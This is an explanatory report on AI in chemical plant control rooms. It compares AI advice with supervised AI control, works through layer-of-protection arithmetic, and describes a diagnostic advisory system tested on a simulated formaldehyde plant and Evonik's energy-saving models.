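# AI advice and supervised AI control in chemical plants: how the two arrangements work and how each is argued to be safe

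## How a chemical plant is controlled and protected

A chemical plant makes its products in reactors, distillation columns and tanks whose temperatures, pressures, levels and flows must stay within limits. Computers make most of the small adjustments. Operators run the process from a control room, where they watch those computers and step in when something goes wrong.

Artificial intelligence is used in the control room in two main ways. With AI advice (AI-in-the-loop), the AI recommends actions and the operator decides and acts. Under supervised AI control (human-in-the-loop), the AI acts on the process and the operator watches, corrects it or takes over. In both cases the plant already has controllers, alarms and shutdown systems, and the AI's effect on safety depends on how it interacts with them.

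### From sensor to valve

In a hypothetical reactor, raw material flows in continuously and undergoes an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Cooling water running through a jacket around the vessel removes the heat. A sensor in the liquid sends the temperature to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, the temperature it has to hold. If the setpoint is 80 °C and the reading is 82 °C, the controller opens the cooling-water valve a little further. The extra water lowers the temperature, and the sensor sends the new reading back to the controller, completing a circuit called a control loop.

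Most plant controllers work out the valve position from a short formula:

valve opening = usual opening + K × (e + (1/T) × the sum of e over time)

Here e is the error, the reading minus the setpoint. K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and T sets how fast the summed part builds up. The summed part keeps moving the valve for as long as any error remains. But the formula does not account for why the temperature is rising, so if the water supply has failed, the controller opens the valve all the way and can do nothing more.

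A large plant has hundreds of these loops. A set of computers called the distributed control system (DCS) runs them and shows their state to operators. Operators can use the DCS to change a setpoint, or to switch a loop from automatic to manual and position the valve directly. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes this routine control from alarms and protection systems. Routine control keeps the process inside its normal operating range, alarms call for a person's attention, and protection systems act when the process passes a safe limit.

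### What the operator does

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the operator's job as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying out control actions. In a normal hour, operators mostly monitor. They check mimic diagrams (schematics of the equipment with live readings) and the alarm list, and watch trend charts for slow drifts that have not yet triggered an alarm. Occasionally they change a setpoint because the feed or the production target has changed. Field operators work out on the plant, doing the tasks that can't be done from a screen.

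Handling an upset is a different sort of work, and much of the skill lies in working out what has failed and keeping the process safe until someone fixes it. Amazu and colleagues had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant and made parts of it fail. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank stopped working. The participant had to notice, switch the nitrogen valve to manual and find the right flow while a pump kept drawing methanol out of the tank and the pressure fell. In the hardest scenario, a cooling system failed in a way that only a field operator could repair, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair was due in the eighteenth minute.

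### Alarms and alarm floods

An alarm alerts the operator, with a sound and a flashing message, that a reading has passed a limit and needs a response. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and plants should set the limit so that the operator has time to carry out that response before matters get worse. Acknowledging an alarm stops the flashing but has no effect on the process.

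*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, sets a target of about one alarm per ten minutes at each operator's console in steady operation, and rates more than two in ten minutes as poor. An operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess the situation, act, and see the reading start to recover before being ready for another alarm. The guidance also suggests that roughly 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a high priority does little to help operators decide what to handle first if half the alarms have it.

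An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The Safety Centre puts the threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and counts the flood as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Its target is for a plant to spend less than 1% of its time in flood. These figures come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the third edition of a guide by EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of that guide.

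Alarm floods happen because equipment is connected. When a cooling pump stops, the operator may get an alarm for low water flow, then for high reactor temperature, high pressure and poor product quality, all from one fault. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process, likewise notes that the right intervention depends on the condition underlying its alarms, which is missed if each alarm is treated as a separate problem. Finding that condition is hard while new alarms keep arriving. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that in the hardest of the formaldehyde scenarios a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none did. Most were students with an hour's training, so experienced operators might well do better.

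Experienced operators have also lost track of what their plant was doing. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the summary of its official investigation, pumps were sending liquid hydrocarbons into a vessel whose outlet valve had stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which leads to the flame that burns off waste gas. The flare system was not able to handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud that ignited about 110 metres away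 and exploded, starting fires that burned for two days.

Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and that the control-room graphics gave them no proper overview of the process. It also cited poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The false valve reading is relevant to AI because software that relied on the same signal would have started from the same mistake.

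### Layers of protection

Plants have several safeguards because any one can fail. A protection layer is a safeguard that can by itself stop an upset from becoming an accident. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, lists the usual layers, starting with the design of the process. For the invented reactor, they might look like this, ending with emergency response, which limits the harm if all the earlier layers fail.

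| Layer | In the example reactor |
|---|---|
| Process design | A small vessel, so that less material can react at once |
| Routine control | The temperature loop in the DCS |
| Alarm and operator response | A high-temperature alarm; the operator starts a standby cooling pump |
| Safety instrumented system | Separate sensors and logic shut off the feed and inject a chemical that stops the reaction |
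| Relief device | A valve that opens at a set pressure and vents the vessel |
| Emergency response | Evacuation and firefighting after a release |

The safety instrumented system (SIS) brings the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit, without waiting for anyone to decide. Each of its functions has a sensor, a computer and a final element such as a shut-off valve. According to PTQ (2025), a refining trade journal, the central design rule is that the SIS shares none of these parts with the routine control system. Otherwise, the fault that caused an upset could also disable the SIS. HSE says that a trip, the automatic action that halts the process, should not normally reset itself.

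As the temperature rises, it reaches the alarm limit first, and the operator has a chance to recover the process before the temperature reaches the higher trip limit, where the SIS acts. If the operator succeeds, production continues without a shutdown and there is no demand on the SIS. A demand is any event that requires a protection layer to act.

All of this has to fit inside the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process safety time*, following the international standard, defines this as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. The period starts when the cooling fails, and some minutes may pass before the temperature reaches the alarm limit. After the operator acts, the reactor also needs time to cool. If only five minutes remain when the alarm sounds, an operator who needs ten cannot prevent the event,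 however skilled. The SIS can act much sooner, but it must also be fast enough in the worst case.

### The example reactor in numbers

If the reactor loses its cooling, the heat from the reaction is no longer removed, so the temperature rises. Reactions run faster when hotter (many roughly double their speed for every 10 °C), so the reaction then releases heat even faster. If nothing is done, the reactor overheats until it bursts or releases its contents, which is the accident to prevent.

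*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) lists ordinary causes of cooling failure: a tripped pump, a blocked line, a hand valve left closed, a stopped cooling-tower fan, weather hotter than the designers allowed for, and a failed water-flow control loop. Because routine control can itself start the upset, the example does not count it as protection.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the method that Bridges and Dowell helped to create, turns such a scenario into a multiplication. It starts with how often the initiating event happens. Each layer then contributes its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. For the example reactor:

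- cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years;
- the operator's response has a PFD of 0.1, so it fails one time in ten;
- the SIS has a PFD of 0.01, so it fails one time in a hundred.

accident frequency = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. With no protection, there would be one every ten years. The operator reduces that to one in a hundred years, and the SIS reduces it by a further factor of a hundred. The example leaves out the relief valve to keep the calculation short.

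The numbers are illustrative but plausible. HSE gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care might achieve. Bridges and colleagues say that each layer typically reduces the frequency by a factor of 10 or 100. A PFD has to cover everything the layer needs in order to work. Bridges and colleagues cite site studies in which relief valves failed with a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, while the probability that someone had left an adjacent block valve closed was 0.01 to 0.04. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* likewise treats the operator's layer as a single function that includes the sensor, the alarm, the person and the equipment the person uses.

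The multiplication holds only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Suppose that half of the SIS's failures came from a temperature sensor that also fed the operator's alarm. Each layer's PFD would be unchanged, but the shared sensor would disable both layers in 0.005 of demands, and both would fail by coincidence in about another 0.0005. The accident frequency would be 0.1 × 0.0055, or 0.00055 a year, more than five times the baseline, and neither layer's own record would reveal the increase. Bridges and colleagues say that without independence, analysts cannot use LOPA and must use methods that trace shared causes, such as fault trees. The safety arguments about each arrangement address how much credit an AI system could be given as a layer and how much it could reduce the credit given to the others.

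Even when the layers are independent, the calculated frequency is a rough estimate. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty in a typical input at a factor of ten either way, and they regard calculated frequencies below 0.0001 a year as meaningless because there is too little experience to check them against. The frequency in the example is right at that limit. They cite nuclear power, where licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor each year. By their count, which includes three unpublished cases, there have been eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or nearly one in a thousand per reactor each year. They advise distrusting the absolute figure and relying on comparisons between alternatives. The chemical reactor in the example is useful for such comparisons, because changing one factor or assumption shows whether the risk rises or falls and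 roughly by how much.

### Three kinds of AI

Three kinds of AI could be used in this system. A predictive model uses plant data to estimate something that hasn't been measured yet, such as the reactor's temperature in ten minutes or, in the work of Amazu and colleagues, whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. A reinforcement learning (RL) controller chooses setpoints or valve positions based on what it has learned by trial and error, usually in a simulator, about which actions earn the most reward over time. A language model can take in alarms and a description of the plant as text and reply with an explanation or a command. The model in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) answers a new alarm with a single action, such as a setpoint change within a range that engineers have validated.

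## Who decides: AI advice and supervised AI control compared

AI advice and supervised AI control differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose the AI produces a new setpoint for the reactor and the operator doesn't respond. Under AI advice, the setpoint has no effect on the process. Under supervised AI control, it takes effect, but the operator can see what the AI is doing and can override it. If the operator can't do both, the AI is running the process unsupervised.

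The test applies to one function at a time, since the same software may recommend feed rates to the operator and set temperatures directly. It also applies only to the AI's output. The ordinary control loops and the SIS keep working in both arrangements, whether or not the operator acts. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) counts those systems as a type of AI because they imitate human control. The new element is software that has learned from data or simulation and chooses the ordinary loops' targets.

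### One setpoint change by two routes

On a hot afternoon, the cooling water for the example reactor is warming. The temperature loop still holds 80 °C, but it needs more and more water to do so. The AI forecasts that the valve will be fully open within the hour, after which the loop could no longer hold the temperature. The AI's solution is to lower the setpoint to 78 °C while some cooling capacity remains. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, the lower temperature cuts the rate of heat release by about 13% at first.

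With AI advice, the recommendation appears on a screen. The operator checks it against the valve trend, perhaps asks a field operator whether a cooling-tower fan has stopped, and types 78 into the DCS. The temperature controller then cools the reactor to the new setpoint. The operator could instead reject the recommendation, choose 79 °C or reduce the feed. If an alarm elsewhere distracts the operator, the setpoint stays at 80 °C.

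Under supervised AI control, the AI itself writes the 78 °C setpoint into the DCS, and the temperature controller responds in the same way. The operator can see the change on the trend display and can restore the old setpoint or switch the AI off. If an alarm elsewhere distracts the operator, the reactor goes to 78 °C.

Which default is better depends on whether the AI is right. If the forecast is correct and nobody reads the advice, the valve reaches its limit, the temperature climbs and the operator gets a high-temperature alarm. An AI controller would already have dealt with the problem. But if a faulty thermometer makes the water seem warmer than it is, unread advice does no harm, while an AI controller runs the reactor too cool and loses product until someone notices. Mistakenly raising the setpoint to 82 °C to make more product would be worse, because it would increase the heat released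 by about 15% when there was little cooling to spare.

### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, make nearly the same distinction for AI systems in general. In one of their examples, people correct a video recommendation system, but the system still picks the videos. In another, software warns a physician who is about to prescribe steroids to a diabetic patient. The physician may keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or may change it because they didn't know about the diabetes. Natarajan and colleagues call the video system human-in-the-loop and the medical one AI-in-the-loop, because the physician is in control and would go on treating patients without the AI. An operator with an AI adviser is in the same position as the physician.

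Their account of bias is less clear-cut. They first trace bias in human-in-the-loop systems to the data and the people who guide the AI, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the model. Later they add that people's interpretation of the output can also bias AI-in-the-loop systems. This matters in a control room because an operator who already suspects the cooling tower will readily accept advice that the tower is at fault, and may dismiss advice that points to the pump.

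They write that developers typically judge human-in-the-loop systems by the AI's own accuracy, but that AI-in-the-loop systems need a broader assessment of how the AI affects the person and the final result. Researchers therefore need ablation studies, in which they remove a component and measure what changes. For the reactor, they would give operators the same upsets with and without the adviser and compare how often the operators keep the temperature within limits. An adviser that is right 95% of the time adds little if operators ignore it or already know what it tells them.

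Accuracy is also too narrow a measure for supervised control of a reactor, because the operator is there to catch the AI's mistakes. A trial therefore has to include some mistakes and record how many the operator catches in time. Natarajan and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not report an experiment. Several of their examples of automation, such as forecasting shipping costs and grading assignments, leave time to correct an error afterwards, but there may be no such time when a reactor is losing its cooling.

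One of their classifications also conflicts with the do-nothing test. They list fraud detection as human-in-the-loop, where an AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. If a flag has no effect until someone confirms it, the AI is only advising, however much of the analysis it does, but if the flag blocks the payment immediately, the AI is in control and the person is supervising.

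Natarajan and colleagues hold that a single domain usually contains both arrangements, one nested inside the other. Checking for drug interactions is defined well enough to automate, but it is part of medical diagnosis, a broader task that needs a person in charge. On the reactor, an AI could control the temperature in steady running, which is a well-defined task. It could advise on whether to keep running with a damaged cooling pump, a decision that is not well defined because it depends on things like the weather, the spare parts in the store and how long a repair would take.

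Official guidance describes a similar mixture. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, lists uses of AI at each level of an industrial site. Some local controllers run small trained models that balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At higher levels, models warn operators of early equipment faults and recommend decisions.

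### Three arrangements in process safety

Rajeevan Arunthavanathan and colleagues divide the field in three in *Process Safety 4.0*, published in the *AIChE Journal* in 2024. Ataei Far, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Decision-Making in Process Safety Risk Management*, summarises the arrangements as follows:

- AI-in-the-loop: the AI assists people, who make the final decisions.
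- Human-in-the-loop: people constantly monitor and influence the AI.
- Human-on-the-loop: the AI operates autonomously but seeks human input when it is uncertain.

AI-in-the-loop is AI advice. The other two are forms of supervised AI control, at least if the AI's actions take effect without approval. They differ in how closely the operator follows the process. An operator who constantly monitors the reactor already knows that the cooling valve has been opening all afternoon. An operator who was doing other work when the AI asked for help has to find that out first, while the temperature may be rising.

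The three arrangements are part of a case against relying on AI alone. *Enhancing Process Safety in Industry 4.0* (2024), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' notice of the paper, gives the reasons that AI is opaque, lacks adaptability and is susceptible to perturbations. *Engineers Explore Intelligence Augmentation To Improve Safety*, an account of the work from Texas A&M, where most of the team is based, lists problems that come with adding people, including human error in the feedback given to the AI, biased judgement, and conflict between the AI's decision and the person's. A plant that keeps an operator in charge therefore needs a rule for when the operator and the AI disagree.

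### Conflicting names

Other authors use the same names differently. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes its framework as human-in-the-loop, but the system tested on the simulated formaldehyde plant recommends procedures and specific values to an operator, who decides whether to apply them. Craig's *Bots and Brains*, a consultant's presentation on AI in process safety, likewise places the operator "in the loop" where the system makes suggestions and the operator makes the final decision.

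In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Schöning and Westerkamp (2023) use the title phrase for an AI that does most of the work and asks the user when it is unsure. Arunthavanathan and colleagues call almost exactly this arrangement human-on-the-loop. In *On the loop*, an article in the trade magazine Gear Technology, a human in the loop approves actions beforehand, while a human on the loop oversees an AI that needs no approval. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines human-in-the-loop most broadly, as human oversight at any stage of an AI system's life, from collecting the data to using the result.

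The confusion probably arises because people have different loops in mind. For a control engineer, the loop runs from the sensor to the valve, and an operator who carries out each recommendation is part of it. AI researchers more often start with a system that works by itself and then add a person to correct it.

The rest of this report classifies each system by the do-nothing test, whatever the source calls it. It uses "AI-in-the-loop" only for AI advice and "human-in-the-loop" only for supervised AI control. The system that Abbas and colleagues tested therefore counts as AI advice.

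### Between advice and control

The best-known scale between the two comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. Its ten levels describe how far a computer takes over the decision and the action. The paper also divides a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. On the reactor, software might gather the readings, forecast the valve position and select 78 °C without help, but leave the operator to enter the number.

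| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The AI changes nothing |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | The AI changes nothing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The AI changes nothing |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts | The suggestion takes effect |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or when it selects to | The action takes effect |
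| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | The action takes effect, without supervision |

The boundary between advice and control falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the operator presses a button to approve each action. This takes less effort than typing in a setpoint, but it also makes it easier for a busy operator to approve without checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a scale for software agents in general, lists how to prevent meaningless approvals as an open question. An operator who approves everything unread is not really deciding, even though the design still counts as AI advice.

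At one level of its scale, *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) requires human approval for an agent's actions unless someone can reverse them or measures limit the harm. The paper treats a change to stored program code as reversible and a control command to a chemical process as irreversible. For setpoints, the size and timing of the change also matter. An operator can usually undo a move from 80 °C to 78 °C within minutes, but a move to 90 °C might start a temperature rise that the cooling cannot stop.

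A program can also approve commands. *OperAItor* separates proposing a command from validating and executing it, and the validator may be a set of fixed rules, a simulation or another language model. A command that passes takes effect even if nobody is watching. If an operator validated the commands instead, the same software would be providing AI advice.

At level 6, the AI acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, called the veto window. A two-minute window may be plenty on a quiet shift, but during an alarm flood it could easily close before the operator has read the message. Lengthening the window would also delay the AI's correct actions, and once the cooling has failed, each minute of waiting uses up process safety time.

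An AI can combine the two arrangements by acting by itself when its estimated confidence is high and referring the decision to the operator when it is low. The designer has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Schöning and Westerkamp describe two safeguards that need no answer. In one, a conventional controller takes over from the AI when a value passes a threshold. In the other, the conventional controller stays in charge and the AI only fine-tunes its output within fixed limits. Limits also help when the AI is confident but wrong, because it doesn't refer those decisions to the operator.

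Authority can also change with the phase of operation. *Achieving Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer) describes a plant where predictive control has stabilised normal running but start-up and shutdown still need a lot of manual work. In such a plant, an AI might control the reactor during normal running and only advise during start-up. The operator would then always have to know which arrangement applied, because doing nothing would have a different effect in each.

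Abbas and colleagues propose changing authority according to the operator's condition. Their extended framework would trigger automated intervention when it detects a rising workload or predicts that the operator is likely to fail. They also foresee it taking control and requesting approval for the recovery. Help would arrive when the operator needed it, but if the system acted without approval, the default would switch from advice to control when the operator was least able to notice the change.

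### Autonomy scales for process plants

Litjens and colleagues present a scale of autonomy for whole plants, developed by WIB and NAMUR, two associations of companies that use process automation. It runs from level 0, fully manual, to level 5, fully autonomous. At level 3, selected units are semi-autonomous, and people must step in when conditions leave a defined range. At level 4, selected units run by themselves between planned shutdowns. At level 5, all units do, and people mainly do maintenance.

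This scale measures how much of a plant runs without people, and for how long. Supervised AI control of a single unit fits at level 3 or 4. AI advice is harder to place because a plant could have excellent AI advice and still depend on operators to make every change.

*Autonomous systems*, by Gamer and Isaksson at the automation company ABB, proposes a different six-level scale. Level 1 is decision support, and at level 2 the system takes control for limited periods when an operator asks it to. At level 3, people either confirm the system's proposed solutions or act as a fallback. The do-nothing test separates these two roles, because an unconfirmed proposal changes nothing, while a system with a human fallback keeps acting until someone takes over. Operators therefore can't tell from a level 3 rating alone what will happen if they don't respond.

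A higher level of autonomy is not always the better choice. *Trendbericht Prozessautomation*, a trend report from the process-industry trade fair ACHEMA, advises companies to first agree on which functions should become autonomous and what benefit they expect. It notes that the answer will differ between a refinery that runs continuously and a plant that makes varying products in batches.

For a single function on the example reactor, the two arrangements compare as follows.

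| | AI advice | Supervised AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The AI receives plant data; the operator receives its recommendation, the plant displays and reports from the field | The AI receives plant data and operating limits; the operator receives the plant displays and a record of the AI's actions |
| Default outcome if the operator does nothing | The setpoint stays at 80 °C | The setpoint moves to 78 °C |
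| Operator's task | Judge the recommendation, then act on it, change it or refuse it | Monitor the process and the AI, and correct it or take over when necessary |
| Typical failure | The operator follows wrong advice, or rejects or misses correct advice | The AI acts wrongly and the operator notices too late |
| Right measure of success | How well operators manage the process with the AI, compared with operators without it | How well the AI controls the process, and how often operators catch and correct its mistakes in time |

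## How AI advice is produced and becomes an action

Before an operator can act on AI advice, software has to collect the readings, detect that something is wrong, estimate the cause, choose a response and display it. The operator then checks the recommendation and acts, and new readings show whether the action worked. An early mistake can affect every later step, so a clear and detailed recommendation may be based on readings from one faulty sensor.

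The system that Abbas and colleagues tested on the simulated formaldehyde plant covers this whole path. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. An influence diagram, a network that links causes, decisions and costs through probabilities, finds the fault and picks the procedure. RL agents then calculate exact values for the controllers.

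### From readings to a diagnosis

The software starts with live data from the control system, including flows, pressures, temperatures and whether each controller is in automatic or manual. Some readings may be wrong or out of date, and the data may omit facts that no sensor records, such as a field operator having closed a hand valve.

An ordinary alarm compares one reading with one limit. The influence diagram tests whether the readings make sense together. In the first scenario, the nitrogen flow into the methanol tank is low while its controller is in automatic. Either observation is unremarkable by itself, but a working automatic controller would keep the flow near 4 m³ an hour. The software measures the mismatch like this:

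conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …)]

The top of the fraction is how often the observations would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they coincide according to the diagram. A result above zero signals a possible fault.

Suppose the controller is in automatic 90% of the time, the flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true 0.5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time, nine times as often, so the conflict is log 9, about 2.2. The software then adds a possible fault and repeats the calculation. If the controller is in a failed state 0.5% of the time, and all three conditions hold 0.4% of the time, the conflict drops to about −2.9. A failed controller therefore explains the readings, which raise the probability of that fault from 0.5% to 80%.

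Mietkiewicz and colleagues calculated most of the diagram's probabilities from physical equations rather than plant records. The gas law, for example, gives the tank's pressure from the amount of nitrogen and the space it fills. Because the diagram uses ranges instead of exact values, the team sampled 25 values within each input range and counted how often the calculated pressure fell into each output range. An error in an equation would distort every forecast. The paper's printed gas formula is correct, but the text describes the temperature as 298 °C instead of 298 kelvin (25 °C). A programmer who used that temperature would calculate nearly twice the true pressure.

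Different faults can also look alike. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the software first attributes the low flow to the control valve. It checks again ten seconds later, finds that the mismatch persists and changes its diagnosis to the supply. The delay is short, but the software can diagnose only the faults that its designers included in the diagram. An unlisted fault might leave the mismatch unexplained or, worse, be mistaken for a listed one. The designers judged a model of the whole process infeasible, so they modelled the tank and built a narrower model for the third scenario, the cooling failure.

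### Choosing an action

A diagnosis is rarely certain, so the software compares how each action would turn out under each possible fault. It scores an action by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | evidence)

Here h is a possible fault and P(h | evidence) is its probability given the readings. U(a, h) is the value of the outcome if the operator takes action a and the fault is h. The software recommends the action with the highest score.

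In the example reactor, suppose the temperature reading has reached 84 °C and is still climbing, although the controller has signalled the cooling valve to open fully. The software estimates a probability of 0.7 that the valve is stuck and 0.3 that the temperature sensor is reading too high. The operator could open a bypass, a pipe that carries cooling water around the valve, or could first send a field operator to check.

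| Action | Value if the valve is stuck | Value if the sensor is faulty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bypass | 80 | −40 | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−40) = 44 |
| Check first | 10 | 30 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 |

If the valve is stuck, the bypass restores the cooling. But if the sensor is faulty, the controller is already overcooling the reactor, and the bypass cools it further. The reaction then slows, and unreacted material builds up that may react all at once when the reactor warms again. Checking first takes several minutes, which prolongs the loss of cooling if the valve is stuck but prevents this buildup from getting worse if the sensor is faulty.

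The software recommends the bypass, which scores 44, over checking first, which scores 16. Both actions would score 20 if the probability of a stuck valve were 0.5, and below that probability the software would recommend checking first. The recommendation also depends on the values the engineers assign to the outcomes. If they had rated the harm from overcooling at −140 instead of −40, the bypass would score 14 and the software would recommend checking first, even with the same readings and diagnosis.

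Mietkiewicz and colleagues base their values on the cost of accidents, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. Whoever builds such a model has to decide which losses to count, because a model that included only damaged equipment would allow more risk than one that also included injuries.

Because the tank's pressure keeps changing, the diagram repeats the calculation over ten one-minute steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. This lets the software warn of an event up to ten minutes ahead and choose a sequence of actions. The forecast assumes the operator makes the right decision at every later step, so it will be too optimistic when the operator is overloaded.

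In the first scenario, the best option is to switch the nitrogen controller to manual and set a flow of between 4 and 7 m³ an hour. The range is wide because narrower ranges would make the probability tables too large to calculate in time. An RL agent specialised for this kind of fault then uses recent readings and control actions to propose an exact flow of 5.6 m³ an hour. The agent's reward depends on how close the readings stay to their setpoints and doesn't include the accident costs, which are only in the diagram.

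Because the agent's reasoning is hard to inspect, Abbas and colleagues made the software show the agent's value only if it lies inside the diagram's range. If the agent proposed 9, the operator would see the procedure and the range of 4 to 7, but no exact value. This check limits the harm from an erratic agent, but it can't catch a poor value inside the range. It also gives little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the range would then be for the wrong fault.

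### From the screen to the valve

The recommendation appears in a suggestion box on a screen that also shows the alarm list, the standard procedures and a production graph. The box displays the fault, its possible consequences and a shortened procedure with only the steps that matter now. When the advice changes, an acknowledge button starts to blink. The simulator has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant, so an operator could easily miss the blinking button during an alarm flood. An operator who notices it may already be halfway through the previous procedure.

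The diagram can also calculate how likely an event is and when it might happen, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that showing all this could overwhelm the operator. They suggest adding a "what if" display that forecasts the result of following the advice.

The operator's check is most useful when it draws on information the software didn't use. Suppose a field operator in the bypass example reads a separate gauge on the reactor, and it shows 80 °C. If that reading is ten times as likely with a faulty sensor as with a stuck valve, the probability of a stuck valve drops from 0.7 to about 0.19. The bypass now scores −17, while checking first scores 26. Looking at the temperature trend again would have added little, because it comes from the sensor that may be faulty.

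Participants who accepted the advice in the formaldehyde study pressed the acknowledge button and then made the change themselves. The button had no effect on the process, so a participant could acknowledge the advice and forget to act on it, type 56 instead of 5.6, or adjust the wrong controller. Even a correct value goes out of date, since the agent calculated it for the conditions at the time. Abbas and colleagues say that an agent needs to account for the operator's delay to give robust suggestions.

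After the change, the software uses the new readings to update its advice. In the second scenario, it recommends switching to a backup nitrogen supply, which takes two minutes to start, and reducing the pump's power in the meantime so that the tank loses pressure more slowly. Once the pressure has recovered, it recommends returning the pump to automatic. In the third scenario, where adjusting the cooling-water flow doesn't help, it recommends calling the supervisor. It then recommends cooling-water temperatures to keep the reactor in range until the repair.

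This feedback depends on the software having a record of what people did. If a field operator opened the reactor's bypass by hand and the DCS had no signal for the bypass position, the software would detect only the falling temperature. It might then infer that the stuck valve was working again.

### Predicting when the operator will fail

Abbas and colleagues propose adding a hidden Markov model of the operator, which uses a sequence of observations to estimate a state that can't be observed directly. The observations are process readings, alarms and records of the operator's actions, such as how many procedures the operator has opened and which controllers are in manual. The model has three hidden states, and it learns how likely each state is to follow another and what pattern of data each tends to produce. For instance, if an operator keeps opening procedures while the reactor heats up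 and the controllers stay unchanged, the data might match the state that usually comes before a failure.

The model predicted failure in the third scenario with 95.8% accuracy, often well before the failure happened. The researchers obtained this figure from recorded sessions and left a live trial for future work. Accuracy also combines missed failures and false predictions of failure, which have different consequences. If operators fail in 5% of upsets, a model that never predicts a failure is right 95% of the time. Before relying on the predictions, a plant would need both error rates and data from its own operators instead of students on a simulator.

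If the model predicts that an operator is likely to fail, the software could warn the operator of the likely consequences, compare the operator's actions with expert practice, or alert a supervisor. Abbas and colleagues note that telling a supervisor about an operator's condition raises ethical questions. They also suggest letting the RL agent carry out the recovery once the operator confirms, but this would require a decision from the same operator the model had just identified as likely to fail.

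### Evonik's models in Marl and Antwerp

Plants already use AI advice to run stable processes more cheaply. Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses it in processing C4 hydrocarbons, which are molecules with four carbon atoms. One of its products is 1-butene, which operators separate from other molecules by distillation. The separation takes a lot of steam because the molecules have such similar properties.

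Conventional simulations of such a process are too slow to guide operators during a shift. Evonik says its engineers built a physical simulation, checked it against operating data and used it to calculate more than a million operating scenarios. They then trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. Evonik calls these grey-box models because they combine known physics with learned patterns. The scenarios include conditions that historical data could not supply because the plant has rarely or never operated under them. However, the AI models also learn any errors in the simulation.

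The system takes in current process data and shows a recommended operating point on a dashboard within seconds. Operators make the final decision. They have traditionally kept a margin to be sure of meeting the product specification. This margin uses extra energy, and the models help operators run closer to the specification limit. Because the margin protects product quality, a bad recommendation is more likely to spoil product than to cause an accident, as long as the plant's ordinary safety limits still apply.

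The best evidence that this saves energy is a paper Evonik's researchers published in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, they found that daily steam use in the 1-butene process fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall the dashboard caused, because the feed, the weather or production volume may also have changed. Evonik's own article reports a similar fall in steam use per unit of product, which would at least account for changes in production volume.

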